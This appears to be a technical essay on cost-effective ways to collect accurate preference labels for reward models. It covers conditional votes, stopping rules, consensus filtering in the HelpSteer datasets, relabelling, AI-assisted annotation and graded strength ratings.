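Giving every pair the same number of votes wastes many of them. If the first two annotators agree, a third can't change the majority. A company can reach the same consensus more cheaply by checking votes as they arrive and paying for more only where the majority could still change.

### A third vote only after a conflict

If annotators err independently on 25% of pairs, two of them disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of pairs. Buying a third vote only for those pairs brings the average to 2.375 votes per pair. The final label is wrong if the first two annotators both err (6.25% of pairs) or if they disagree and the third errs (37.5% × 25% = 9.4%). The total error rate is 15.6%, the same as with three votes on every pair, and the votes cost 21% less.

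Under the earlier rule of thumb, which values a label at (1 − 2p)², the remaining waste is in the second vote, which raises the average value of a pair only from 0.25 to 0.40. The third vote is worth as much as a vote on a new pair, because the two conflicting votes before it cancel out. Labelling each pair once is still best when new pairs are free, but a three-vote majority is now better when a new pair costs more than about 0.54 times as much as a label, instead of 1.25 times.

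A third vote helps less when some pairs are much harder than others. In the earlier example with 5% error on half the pairs and 45% on the other half, 84% of the conflicts fall on the hard half, and the third vote is wrong on 39% of all conflicts. Such pairs need either more votes or a better judge.

### Stopping when one response is far enough ahead

Instead of fixing the number of votes, a company can continue until one response leads by L votes. If each vote has error rate p, then

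final error e = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^L)

average number of votes = L × (1 − 2e) / (1 − 2p)

| Procedure, with 25% error per vote | Average votes per pair | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Always three votes | 3 | 15.6% |
| Third vote only after a conflict | 2.4 | 15.6% |
| Always five votes | 5 | 10.4% |
| Continue to a lead of two | 3.2 | 10.0% |
| Always eleven votes | 11 | 3.4% |
| Continue to a lead of three | 5.6 | 3.6% |

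The saving grows with the accuracy required, but close pairs can be expensive. If people are evenly split, reaching a lead of L votes takes L² votes on average, so a lead of five takes 25, and either option is still equally likely to win.

Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, proposed a rule that eventually gives up on such cases. After t votes, it stops if

|votes for A − votes for B| ≥ C√t − εt

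The first term grows at the same rate as the lead that chance alone tends to produce, and a larger C requires stronger evidence. The second term lowers the required lead as votes accumulate. With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, the required lead is 2.9 after three votes, peaks at 5 after 25 votes, and falls to zero after 100. Abraham and colleagues found that values of ε between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best in simulations where each vote had a 55% to 80% chance of being correct.

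They also tested the rule on 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with ten crowd labels. Using all ten labels gave an error rate of about 11%. The stopping rule reached about the same error with six labels on average.

A company can take the first votes from anyone and send the unsettled pairs to its best annotators, because skill seems to matter most on hard questions. Abraham and colleagues divided 3,000 workers on Microsoft's internal labelling platform into nine groups by accuracy and 2,700 questions into nine groups by difficulty, treating the majority answer as correct. The worst workers' error rate was 4 percentage points higher than the best workers' on the easiest questions and 50 points higher on the hardest. In simulations based on this data, giving good workers more weight as votes accumulated worked better than giving everyone equal weight.

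If the company already knows each annotator's reliability, it can track the odds that each response is better instead of counting votes. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) develops such a method, which decides when to stop collecting labels and whom to ask next, under a cap such as ten labels per item. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) adds that a third label may still be worth collecting after two identical ones if both came from annotators who are often wrong.

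None of these rules can detect an error that most annotators share. On pairs where 80% of annotators choose the wrong response, collecting votes until one response leads by two produces the wrong label 94% of the time, after only 2.9 votes on average. Pairs on which 80% choose correctly take the same average number of votes, so a quick decision is not evidence that the majority is right.

### Asking an expert to settle conflicts

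Adjudication replaces the third vote with a decision by someone more accurate. With two ordinary annotators and an expert who errs on 5% of pairs, the final error is 6.25% + 37.5% × 5% = 8.1%. If an expert decision costs as much as four ordinary labels, the average pair costs 3.5 labels, which makes adjudication both cheaper and more accurate than five ordinary votes.

The expert could instead label every pair alone, with a 5% error rate at the cost of four ordinary labels per pair. By the rule of thumb, if the pairs themselves are free, adjudication is better value only when an expert costs more than about four times as much as an ordinary annotator. Adjudication also misses errors on which the ordinary annotators agree, because the expert never sees those pairs. Where 80% of annotators make the same mistake, two annotators will both make it on 64% of pairs. Sending the expert a small random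 sample of agreed pairs would reveal the problem.

Expert review can change many labels in a medical dataset. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, used chest X-rays that software had originally labelled from the written reports. A board of radiologists later reviewed the images. It found pneumonia-like signs in only 367 of the 808 images labelled as pneumonia, and in 556 (about 8%) of the 6,669 labelled "no finding". Because the board reviewed every image, it could catch errors that a review of conflicts alone would have missed.

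### Letting annotators discuss their reasons

An annotator who knows that water boils below 100 °C on a mountain has only one vote, but could persuade the others by explaining why. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) built a system for such discussions. Workers first answer a question alone and can write a justification. The system then pairs people who disagree in a live chat, where they can challenge each other's reasoning over several messages and change their answers. Either person can end the chat, and the same two people never discuss the same question twice.

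In one test, workers judged whether a sentence supported a claim, such as that a person had lived in a certain place. Discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for an earlier system in which workers read a single prewritten counterargument. In a word-association task with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

These gains depended on preparation. In early trials, many discussions failed because workers didn't understand the instructions, so Chen and colleagues added training that workers had to pass. They also noticed that arguments citing the instructions were more persuasive, so they gave the main rules short names.

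Live discussion takes more annotator time than voting because it occupies two people at once, and some have to wait for a partner. As a rough comparison, if two annotators discuss only their conflicts and settle 90% of them correctly, the final error is 10%, the same as when voting continues to a lead of two. Discussion then saves time only if it takes each person less than about 1.6 times as long as labelling a pair. The case for discussion is stronger when annotators lack the knowledge to judge a pair, because further votes would confirm the mistake. But somebody in the group has to know the answer. If one annotator in five does, two annotators disagree on 32% of such pairs, while a group of five contains a disagreement on 67%.

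The tasks in *Cicero* had right answers, but on questions of taste, annotators may give way to a more insistent partner. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), agreement among three assessors rose as they revised their ratings and consulted one another. Because the aim was to form a consensus, the rise does not show that the ratings became more accurate. Labels given after a discussion are also no longer independent, so a company that wants to estimate reliability should keep the original votes.

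Discussion can be cheaper per label if its conclusions apply to many items. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three people discussed items they had judged differently and wrote new guidelines for later annotators, five for judging toxic comments and six for judging how similar two words are.

### HelpSteer's consensus rule

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets combine conditional votes with filtering. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the following procedure for rating the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4.

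1. Three annotators rate the response.
2. If their ratings differ by more than two points, two more annotators rate it.
3. The three ratings closest to one another count, and the others don't.
4. If even those three differ by more than two points, the response and its partner leave the dataset.

Responses received 3.41 annotators on average, so the conditional rule needed about a third fewer ratings than five for everyone.

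Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after the last step removed about 10% of the samples. The first rise had several causes. The team clarified its guidelines, the supplier had people review each annotation at least twice, and it removed outlying ratings and annotators it considered untrustworthy. About half of all annotations were gone by the end. The figures therefore don't show how much the consensus rule contributed.

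The same project also built a companion dataset by asking annotators directly which response was better, on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels. Keeping the three closest labels for each pair, and dropping pairs where those three spanned more than two points, raised kappa to 0.843. For example, a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its three closest ratings, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero, another 22%, raised kappa to 0.878. The whole increase came from filtering, since no pair was judged again.

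This may not improve accuracy. Suppose each pair gets three votes, each with a 25% chance of being wrong. Deleting the odd one out whenever the votes split leaves only votes that agree, which raises kappa from 0.25 to 1. But the majority labels don't change, and 15.6% of them are still wrong.

Five random ratings from −3 to 3 would pass the filter on every pair, as coin flips would, because at least three always fall on the same side of zero. The labels it kept would have a weighted kappa above 0.8. Filtering can also remove the best label if only one annotator in five has checked the facts.

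Wang and colleagues used the same filter for HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, so the dataset's kappa of 0.890 across all 40,476 pairs also measures agreement only among the labels the filter kept.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) reports a much lower kappa of 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2. This figure includes the samples that the public release leaves out because of high disagreement, so it is most fairly compared with the raw figure of 0.489. The remaining gap may reflect information lost by inferring each preference from the difference between an annotator's two coarse helpfulness ratings instead of using the direct comparison.

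| Judgement | Labels counted | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | After better guidelines, checks and outlier removal | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | Wide spreads also dropped | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2, preference inferred from ratings | All | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, direct comparison | All | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, direct comparison | Closest three, wide spreads dropped | 0.843 |
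| HelpSteer2-Preference, direct comparison | Near-ties also dropped | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, direct comparison | Closest three, wide spreads dropped | 0.890 |

The performance of trained reward models is better evidence of quality. In 2024, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test made of pairs with known answers. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and responses from stronger models, so the gain can't be attributed to the consensus rule alone.

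### What discarding pairs costs

If a company takes two votes per pair and drops every pair on which they differ, 10% of the remaining labels are wrong, and each remaining label takes 2/0.625 = 3.2 votes on average. Continuing to collect votes until one option leads by two gives the same error rate with the same average number of votes, and keeps every pair.

When difficulty varies, discarding pairs with split votes leaves a smaller share of labels wrong than voting until one response leads by two, because it removes mostly hard pairs. In the example with error rates of 5% and 45%, 14.5% of labels are wrong after discarding, compared with 20.2% for a lead of two. But the reward model is then trained on fewer close comparisons, and it learns score gaps even more exaggerated than those from majority labels. For example, a response that leads by 1.5 points wins 99% of unanimous three-vote decisions,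 so a reward model would need a gap of 4.5 points to fit them.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, only about 70% of the pairs passed both filters. With 3.41 annotators per pair, each pair kept required about 4.9 labels. If extra pairs were free, using those labels on separate pairs would be worth 1.2 flawless labels even with a 25% error rate, while a perfect consensus label is worth only one. This comparison assumes random errors, so filtering could still be worthwhile if the dropped pairs contained misleading labels.

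*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tests this trade-off more directly. Three annotators picked the more engaging response in pairs from user traffic. Reward models trained only on unanimous pairs did about as well as models trained on one randomly chosen label for each pair. Unanimity mattered more for testing, because trained models looked hardly better than untrained ones on a test set with one random label per pair. Tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement in training too, according to the paper.

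Strict exclusion is most common in test sets. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built a benchmark for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students compared each pair according to a written criterion, such as whether a response discourages unethical behaviour. The team removed 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators reached no consensus, which left 3,725 pairs. If the students labelled every pair with a valid criterion, each surviving pair required about 3.7 labels. Jin and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.701.

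Excluding pairs on which people disagree makes the answer key more trustworthy, but a reward model could do well on the benchmark and still be badly overconfident about the missing 15%. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three Ph.D. annotators discuss any differences in their rankings of research reports and discard an item only if they still can't agree.

The number of annotators determines how strict such a rule is. For role-play data, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) accepts a quality label if at least two experts from a team of six agree on it. With three annotators and only two options, the same requirement would exclude nothing, because at least two of them would always agree.

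### A second look at the most suspicious labels

Conditional votes require at least two labels on every pair. Active relabelling starts with one label on each and uses a model to choose which ones people should check. Bernhardt and colleagues give each label a priority of

−log m − H

where m is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label and H is the entropy of its prediction, which is highest when the model finds both options equally likely. On the camping pair, where the model gives response A an 82% chance, a label for B has a priority of 1.2. If the model gave A only 55%, the priority would be 0.1. Annotators then review the labels in order, and each item gets new votes until one option has a majority.

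A flag from a reasonably good model makes each new vote more useful. If 25% of all labels are wrong and a second annotator with the same error rate contradicts a randomly chosen one, the two labels are equally likely to be right. But if 60% of flagged labels are wrong, a flagged label that the second annotator contradicts has an 82% chance of being wrong. The company can then reverse it without a third vote.

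Bernhardt and colleagues simulated the process on everyday photographs, with 15% of labels initially wrong, and on chest X-rays, with about 13% wrong. To get 90% of the labels right, random checking needed 2.5 times as many new annotations as their basic model on the photographs and 3 times as many on the X-rays. In another test with 30% of the photograph labels wrong, relabelling a third of the training images raised a classifier's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.4%, while fully correct labels would have given 73.6%.

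Relabelling may be most valuable for test data. With 40% of test labels wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 65.8% appeared slightly better than one with 69.9%. Relabelling 10% of the test set was just enough to rank the two correctly, and relabelling 20% widened the gap to 0.6 points. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning test labels to an acceptable level before spending money on training labels.

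*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) divides a fixed budget between labelling new images and rechecking old ones with the same annotator. The method first favours images near the boundary between two classes, then gradually shifts towards images whose labels differ from those of similar images. The table shows classifiers' accuracy late in training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the first column, 30% of labels had random errors. In the second, errors followed a pattern, such as labelling a 7 as a 1. DFAL and ActiveLab are existing methods for selecting items to label.

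| Choice of labels to recheck | Random errors | Patterned errors |
|---|---|---|
| None, all money spent on new images | – | 70.1% |
| Random | 88% | 74.2% |
| DFAL | 89% | 80.9% |
| ActiveLab | 91% | 83.7% |
| Forhad and Shi's method | 95% | 84.9% |

When errors followed a pattern, rechecking even randomly chosen labels worked better than labelling only new images. The advantage over ActiveLab was small, and ActiveLab was ahead at two earlier points. When only 10% of labels were wrong, the choice of method made little difference.

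The theory behind using the same annotator is weaker than these results. Forhad and Shi assume that an annotator's errors are rare and independent, and use a Poisson distribution for the probability of k errors on one item:

P(k) = e^(−α) α^k / k!

where α is the annotator's error rate. For α = 0.3, this gives a 0.3% chance of three errors. But if an annotator looks three times and errs independently with probability 0.3, the chance of three errors is 0.3³ = 2.7%, and the chance that at least two looks are wrong is 21.6%. Independence itself is doubtful too, because mistakes from missing knowledge recur. If half of an annotator's errors are of this kind, repeated looks can't bring a 25% error rate below 12.5%. Forhad and Shi's experiments flip labels artificially, so they don't test how people behave on a second look.

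In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called the response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Independent errors at a rate of 20% would give the same 68%, but so would a mixture of fixed mistakes and random choices on close pairs. Asking the same annotator again averages out only random errors, so if missing knowledge is the suspected cause, the second look should go to a different annotator, preferably one who knows the subject.

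## Better instructions, tools and AI help for each judgement

A search engine can give annotators facts they lack, and written criteria can direct their attention to the differences that matter. This help can therefore reduce even the errors that annotators share. But it takes time, and annotators may copy the mistakes of an AI model that helps them.

### The Skywork experiment

The most direct test on preference labels is in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where the same annotators labelled pairs under three conditions:

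1. They saw only the conversation and the two responses.
2. They also saw notes that AI models had written about the pair. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for that particular comparison.
3. They had the notes and also followed a checking protocol that gave them outside tools.

The protocol required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims. They had an AI model run code and verify the result. They could consult AI assistants on other questions but had to make the final decision themselves. To save time, AI models checked pairs for questions with objective answers in advance and marked each response as correct or incorrect. If annotators still couldn't tell which response was better, they discarded the pair.

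For the camping pair, the guideline might require the temperature to be right for 3,000 metres. Annotators would then look at the number, but anyone who believed that water boils at 100 °C everywhere would still choose response B unless they looked up the boiling point at that altitude.

The team judged each set of labels by how much it raised a reward model's average benchmark score.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
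|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| AI-written notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Notes and the checking protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each condition used different pairs, so annotators couldn't rely on memory. The three subsets had a similar mix of tasks, objectivity and controversy. Before the experiment, the team trained a reward model on each subset and found that the final scores differed by at most 0.6 points, so a difference of that size could come from the pairs themselves. The 0.4-point gain from plain labelling is within that range, and the further 0.7 points from the notes are barely outside it. The 2.1 points that the protocol added are much harder to attribute to the pairs.

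The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the tools, so most of the gain may have come from the search engine or from the AI assistants. Annotators may also have adopted an assistant's answer without much thought. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because AI labels alone raised the score by only 0.1 points in a companion test, although the annotators had access to some stronger models than that test used.

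In a separate check, the AI tools seemed to help mainly with facts. Labels from people without the tools matched verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Combined human and AI labels matched the verified labels on 87% and 77%. This comparison somewhat favours the tools, because the annotators who produced the verified labels had used them.

The team also did not compare the three conditions with spending the same money on extra votes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. Each label cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes, but the team does not give separate figures for each condition.

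The rule of thumb for the value of a label shows how low an error rate the missing comparison would have to find. Suppose an ordinary label has a 25% chance of being wrong and the protocol triples its cost. The protocol then has to reduce the error rate below 15.6% to beat three votes on the same pair, and below 6.7% to beat single labels on three new pairs, if those pairs cost nothing to produce. If the protocol raises the cost by only half, an error rate below 19% is enough to beat labelling new pairs. These limits assume random errors, so a search is worth more when annotators share a false belief.

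### Evidence instead of more votes

The closest published comparison between tools and extra votes is in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked Prolific workers, who could search the web, to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. A single worker matched the verified answer 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, averaging 5.5 workers per sentence, matched it 80.6%. If errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard, five votes would have reached about 90%.

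Jain and colleagues then focused on 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. The majority vote of unaided workers had been right on 71.3% of these. In a later round, workers saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict. A single worker with this evidence was right 75.1% of the time. At each round's average pace, one judgement with evidence took about 4 minutes, while 5.5 unaided judgements took about 13. One worker with evidence was therefore slightly more accurate than the majority vote and took about a third of the working time, not counting the cost of running the AI.

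Some of that advantage may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. When separate groups worked during the same period, evidence raised individual workers' accuracy by only four points, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Evidence also works well with majority voting, which was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences when workers had evidence.

The evidence no longer helped when Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, who were by then more practised. Their single unaided judgements on the full set were right 82.7% of the time, a larger improvement than voting had produced in the first round. A company with experienced annotators should therefore test a tool on them, since results from newcomers may not apply.

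Running code can expose errors that reading it doesn't. In *SCCGBench* (2026), two annotators judged by eye whether AI-written code for calling web services would run. They agreed closely with each other but matched an automatic test only 55% of the time (kappa 0.05). More annotators like them would probably have made the same mistakes.

AI annotators can have the same problem. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI annotators compared correct and incorrect answers to difficult programming problems and preferred the incorrect ones more often than not. Tools that ran the code raised one annotator's accuracy from 31% to 71% and another's from 38% to 72%.

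*BigCodeArena* (2025) lets people see programs run before they vote for one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed those votes and found that in 41% of model pairs, the more popular model won no more than 60% of the votes. The paper suggests that people still disagree about readability, efficiency and design after seeing the code run. The margins may also be narrow because the models were about equally good.

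### Written criteria and written reasons

A narrower question can sometimes replace a tool. The *SCCGBench* annotators' kappa with the automatic test rose from 0.05 to 0.90 when they checked three details of each web request (the server, the endpoint and the request method) instead of judging whether the code would run. The test passes code when those three details are right, so with the new question annotators knew exactly where to look.

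For preferences, a criterion can also decide which of two good responses should win. In the Omni-Reward benchmark, Jin and colleagues had annotators write several criteria for each prompt, then choose the better response under each one. Reward models receive the criterion too, so the right answer for a pair can depend on it. If both camping answers were correct, the short one would win under "easy to read while cooking" and the long one under "explains the physics". Using separate criteria turns some genuine disagreement into separate questions with clearer answers, but the team still had to drop pairs on which annotators reached no consensus.

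AI models can write criteria more cheaply, but someone has to check them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people reviewed the AI-written notes on 500 pairs. The task type was correct in 96.2% of the notes and the task's objectivity in 87.4%, and the guidelines scored an average of 4.03 out of 5. A bad guideline can do more harm than a careless annotator, because all the annotators who follow it make the same mistake, which raises their agreement. The paper also acknowledges that fixed guidelines may leave out minority preferences.

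Some projects ask annotators to explain their choices. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected written reasons and tested them as training data. A model trained to write a reason before choosing scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one trained only to choose scored 90.0%. Training on the reasons therefore didn't help, at least with fewer than 7,000 pairs and no fixed format for what annotators wrote.

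That result doesn't show whether writing a reason makes annotators choose more carefully. To find out, a company would have to require reasons from a random half of its annotators and compare the two halves' accuracy. A plausible reason is weak evidence of a careful choice, since people in Wu's experiment gave reasons for choices they had never made. Reasons are more useful for diagnosing mistakes. If several annotators write that response B is better because water always boils at 100 °C, a reviewer can correct that false belief for everyone.

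### AI critiques and wrong advice

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to help people review code by pointing out errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, which gave the team known errors to train and test the critic on. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

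Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. Their reviews were more thorough than those by people alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted comments but added them less often. The study measured the quality of written reviews, so it doesn't show how much critiques would improve preference labels.

Later experiments measured the accuracy of the judgements themselves, including cases where the AI was wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight datasets, covering questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some people saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, each with a reason. For others, Gemini divided the question into steps and filled in those it was confident about. The table shows Shi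 and colleagues' results for the most common answer among three people, and Jain and colleagues' results for single workers.

| AI help | Overall, without help | Overall, with help | AI wrong, without help | AI wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 69.3% | 73.3% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| Three possible answers (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
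| Partly completed steps (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = a × gain when the AI is right − (1 − a) × loss when it is wrong

where a is the AI's accuracy. The three possible answers raised human accuracy by 7.3 points when Sonnet was right and lowered it by 16.1 points when Sonnet was wrong. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions, so the losses slightly outweighed the gains. With effects of this size, an AI has to be right about 69% of the time for the help to break even. For the partly completed steps, the gain was 11.5 points and the loss 14.4, which puts the break-even point at about 56%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference.

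The remaining errors can change a lot even when overall accuracy changes little. People with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, so their errors overlapped more with the AI's. These figures already come from groups of three, and more votes from people with the same help are unlikely to recover the lost corrections. Showing people alternative answers didn't protect them from the AI's mistakes either. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of the two alternatives was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another.

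The kind of AI help workers get seems to matter more than whether they get any. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. Showing workers two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

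Other recent work supports showing evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help that included citations for people reviewing court cases in which the defendant had not responded. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by 24% to 34%. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose the law that applied to illegal online content. Some received a conventional AI explanation and others received "evaluative" help, an approach that usually sets out evidence for and against several options. When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct choice were about 11 times as high with evaluative help. An increase of that size would, for example, raise accuracy from 20% to 73%.

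People also accept some kinds of wrong advice more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. People accepted about 18% of figures with altered digits, 23% of those from the wrong part of the table, and 69% of those where finding the error required understanding the rules for what to count.

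Beck and colleagues also required some participants to correct any AI figure they rejected. These participants rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. Participants who were more favourable towards AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Experience may make people less likely to be misled. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions about tutoring misled both crowd workers and experienced tutors, but the crowd workers relied on them more under several conditions.

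For preference labels, these results suggest asking annotators for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, so that agreeing is not easier. A company can also record each annotator's choice before showing any advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, and it also gives the company an independent label for estimating reliability. To measure over-reliance directly, the company can attach deliberately wrong critiques to some gold questions and compare the answers with those of annotators who saw no critique.

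### Fatigue, time pressure and distress

Working conditions could also affect accuracy, but there is little direct evidence from preference labelling. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesises that long exposure to distressing material, under heavy workloads and with little support, leads annotators to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The paper describes how to look for this effect but reports no measurements of annotators. The evidence it cites on psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

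Its mathematics shows why such a change would matter if it happened. Suppose a share f of labels comes from annotators in an altered state, and that state raises their chance of choosing a comforting response by δ. The average chance then rises by

f × δ

In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, which turns an even split on a pair into 53% to 47%. A Bradley-Terry reward model would fit this with a score gap of 0.12. Reinforcement learning would then multiply the odds of the comforting response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

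Collecting more votes under the same conditions would not remove the average shift, even if each annotator's state varied independently. Shared conditions would also make the votes correlated, so each would add less information. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their average is about as precise as one from 48 independent people. These values are an illustration from the paper, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators.

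One of the paper's five predictions is that annotators' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content. Only companies with individual annotators' records can test this. The paper's planned pilot would instead compare how three training stages of an open model respond to 200 prompts. This would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, but it couldn't show that annotators' working conditions caused any difference.

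Time records are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment sped up from an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables to 48 seconds on each later one. Total time by itself had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower participants were more accurate once the analysis accounted for other characteristics. Participants set their own pace, so neither result shows how a strict time limit would affect accuracy.

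A company can test for fatigue by randomly assigning gold questions to the beginning or end of a shift. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% probability takes about 700 answers from each period, or seven per period from each of 100 annotators. If accuracy falls towards the end of a shift, the company can try shorter shifts. It can also test the effect of time pressure by randomly varying the time limit.

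## Recording strength, ties and response time with each label

Someone who has read two responses usually knows whether their preference is strong, slight or almost absent, but a label that records only the preferred response leaves this out. Annotators could report it in the same click, by choosing "A is much better" instead of "A is better". A strength rating adds a few seconds, while a second vote requires another person to read both responses, so the rating can be worth collecting even if it adds only a little information.

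### Thresholds on the score gap

The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to graded answers. Suppose an annotator's impression of a pair is the score gap d = r(A) − r(B) plus random noise, and the annotator's answer depends on which interval the impression falls into. The chance of an answer whose interval runs from l to u is

σ(u − d) − σ(l − d)

Statisticians call this an ordered logit model. A tie corresponds to the interval around zero. With two answers and a single threshold at zero, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

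During training, each recorded answer pushes the gap up or down by an amount proportional to

push = σ(u − d) + σ(l − d) − 1

In the camping pair, the reward model scores response A 1.5 points higher than response B. Suppose impressions between −0.5 and 0.5 count as ties, those between 0.5 and 2 as "slightly better", and those above 2 as "much better", with the same thresholds in the other direction.

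| Recorded answer | Probability | Push on A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 38% | +0.62 |
| A slightly better | 35% | −0.11 |
| Tie | 15% | −0.61 |
| B slightly better | 9% | −0.85 |
| B much better | 3% | −0.97 |
| Plain choice of A | 82% | +0.18 |
| Plain choice of B | 18% | −0.82 |

A "much better" label widens A's lead more than three times as strongly as a plain choice of A. A "slightly better" label narrows the lead a little, because 1.5 is already above the middle of the "slightly better" interval.

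The average squared push measures how much information an answer gives about the size of the gap. It is 0.30 for the graded answers and 0.15 for the plain choice, so one graded label gives about as much information as two plain ones here. A graded label gives only 26% more information than a plain one when the responses are equally good, but more than four times as much at a gap of three points, where the winner is almost certain in advance and almost all the new information comes from the strength. These figures assume that annotators behave as the model describes.

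Projects that allow ties often drop them before training, although the threshold model can use them. Dropping ties distorts the scores. In this example, A wins 86% of the remaining labels, compared with 82% of forced choices, so a Bradley-Terry model would fit a gap of 1.8 points instead of 1.5.

### Gains from training on strength

Before anyone applied this model to reward modelling, developers used rules with hand-picked numbers to account for preference strength. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learned the thresholds during training instead. They trained reward models from three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with labels from −3 to 3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Their best version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, came first in seven of the 12 combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark.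 The table gives each method's average over all 12.

| Method | Use of preference strength | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds | Fits an interval to each strength | 71.1% |
| Scaled loss | Multiplies the training loss by 1, 2 or 3 | 69.4% |
| Margin | Demands a wider score gap for stronger preferences | 69.1% |
| Soft labels | Treats stronger preferences as more probably correct | 66.8% |

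Afsharrad and colleagues compared thresholds with plain binary training only once, for a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. The threshold model ranked 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, 35% fewer than the binary model's 433. The average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs also fell from 3.8 points to 0.5, but part of that fall may only be a change of scale, because the method penalises large thresholds and this keeps all its scores small. The labels also combine several annotators' ratings after a consensus filter, so the result doesn't show how much one person's strength rating is worth.

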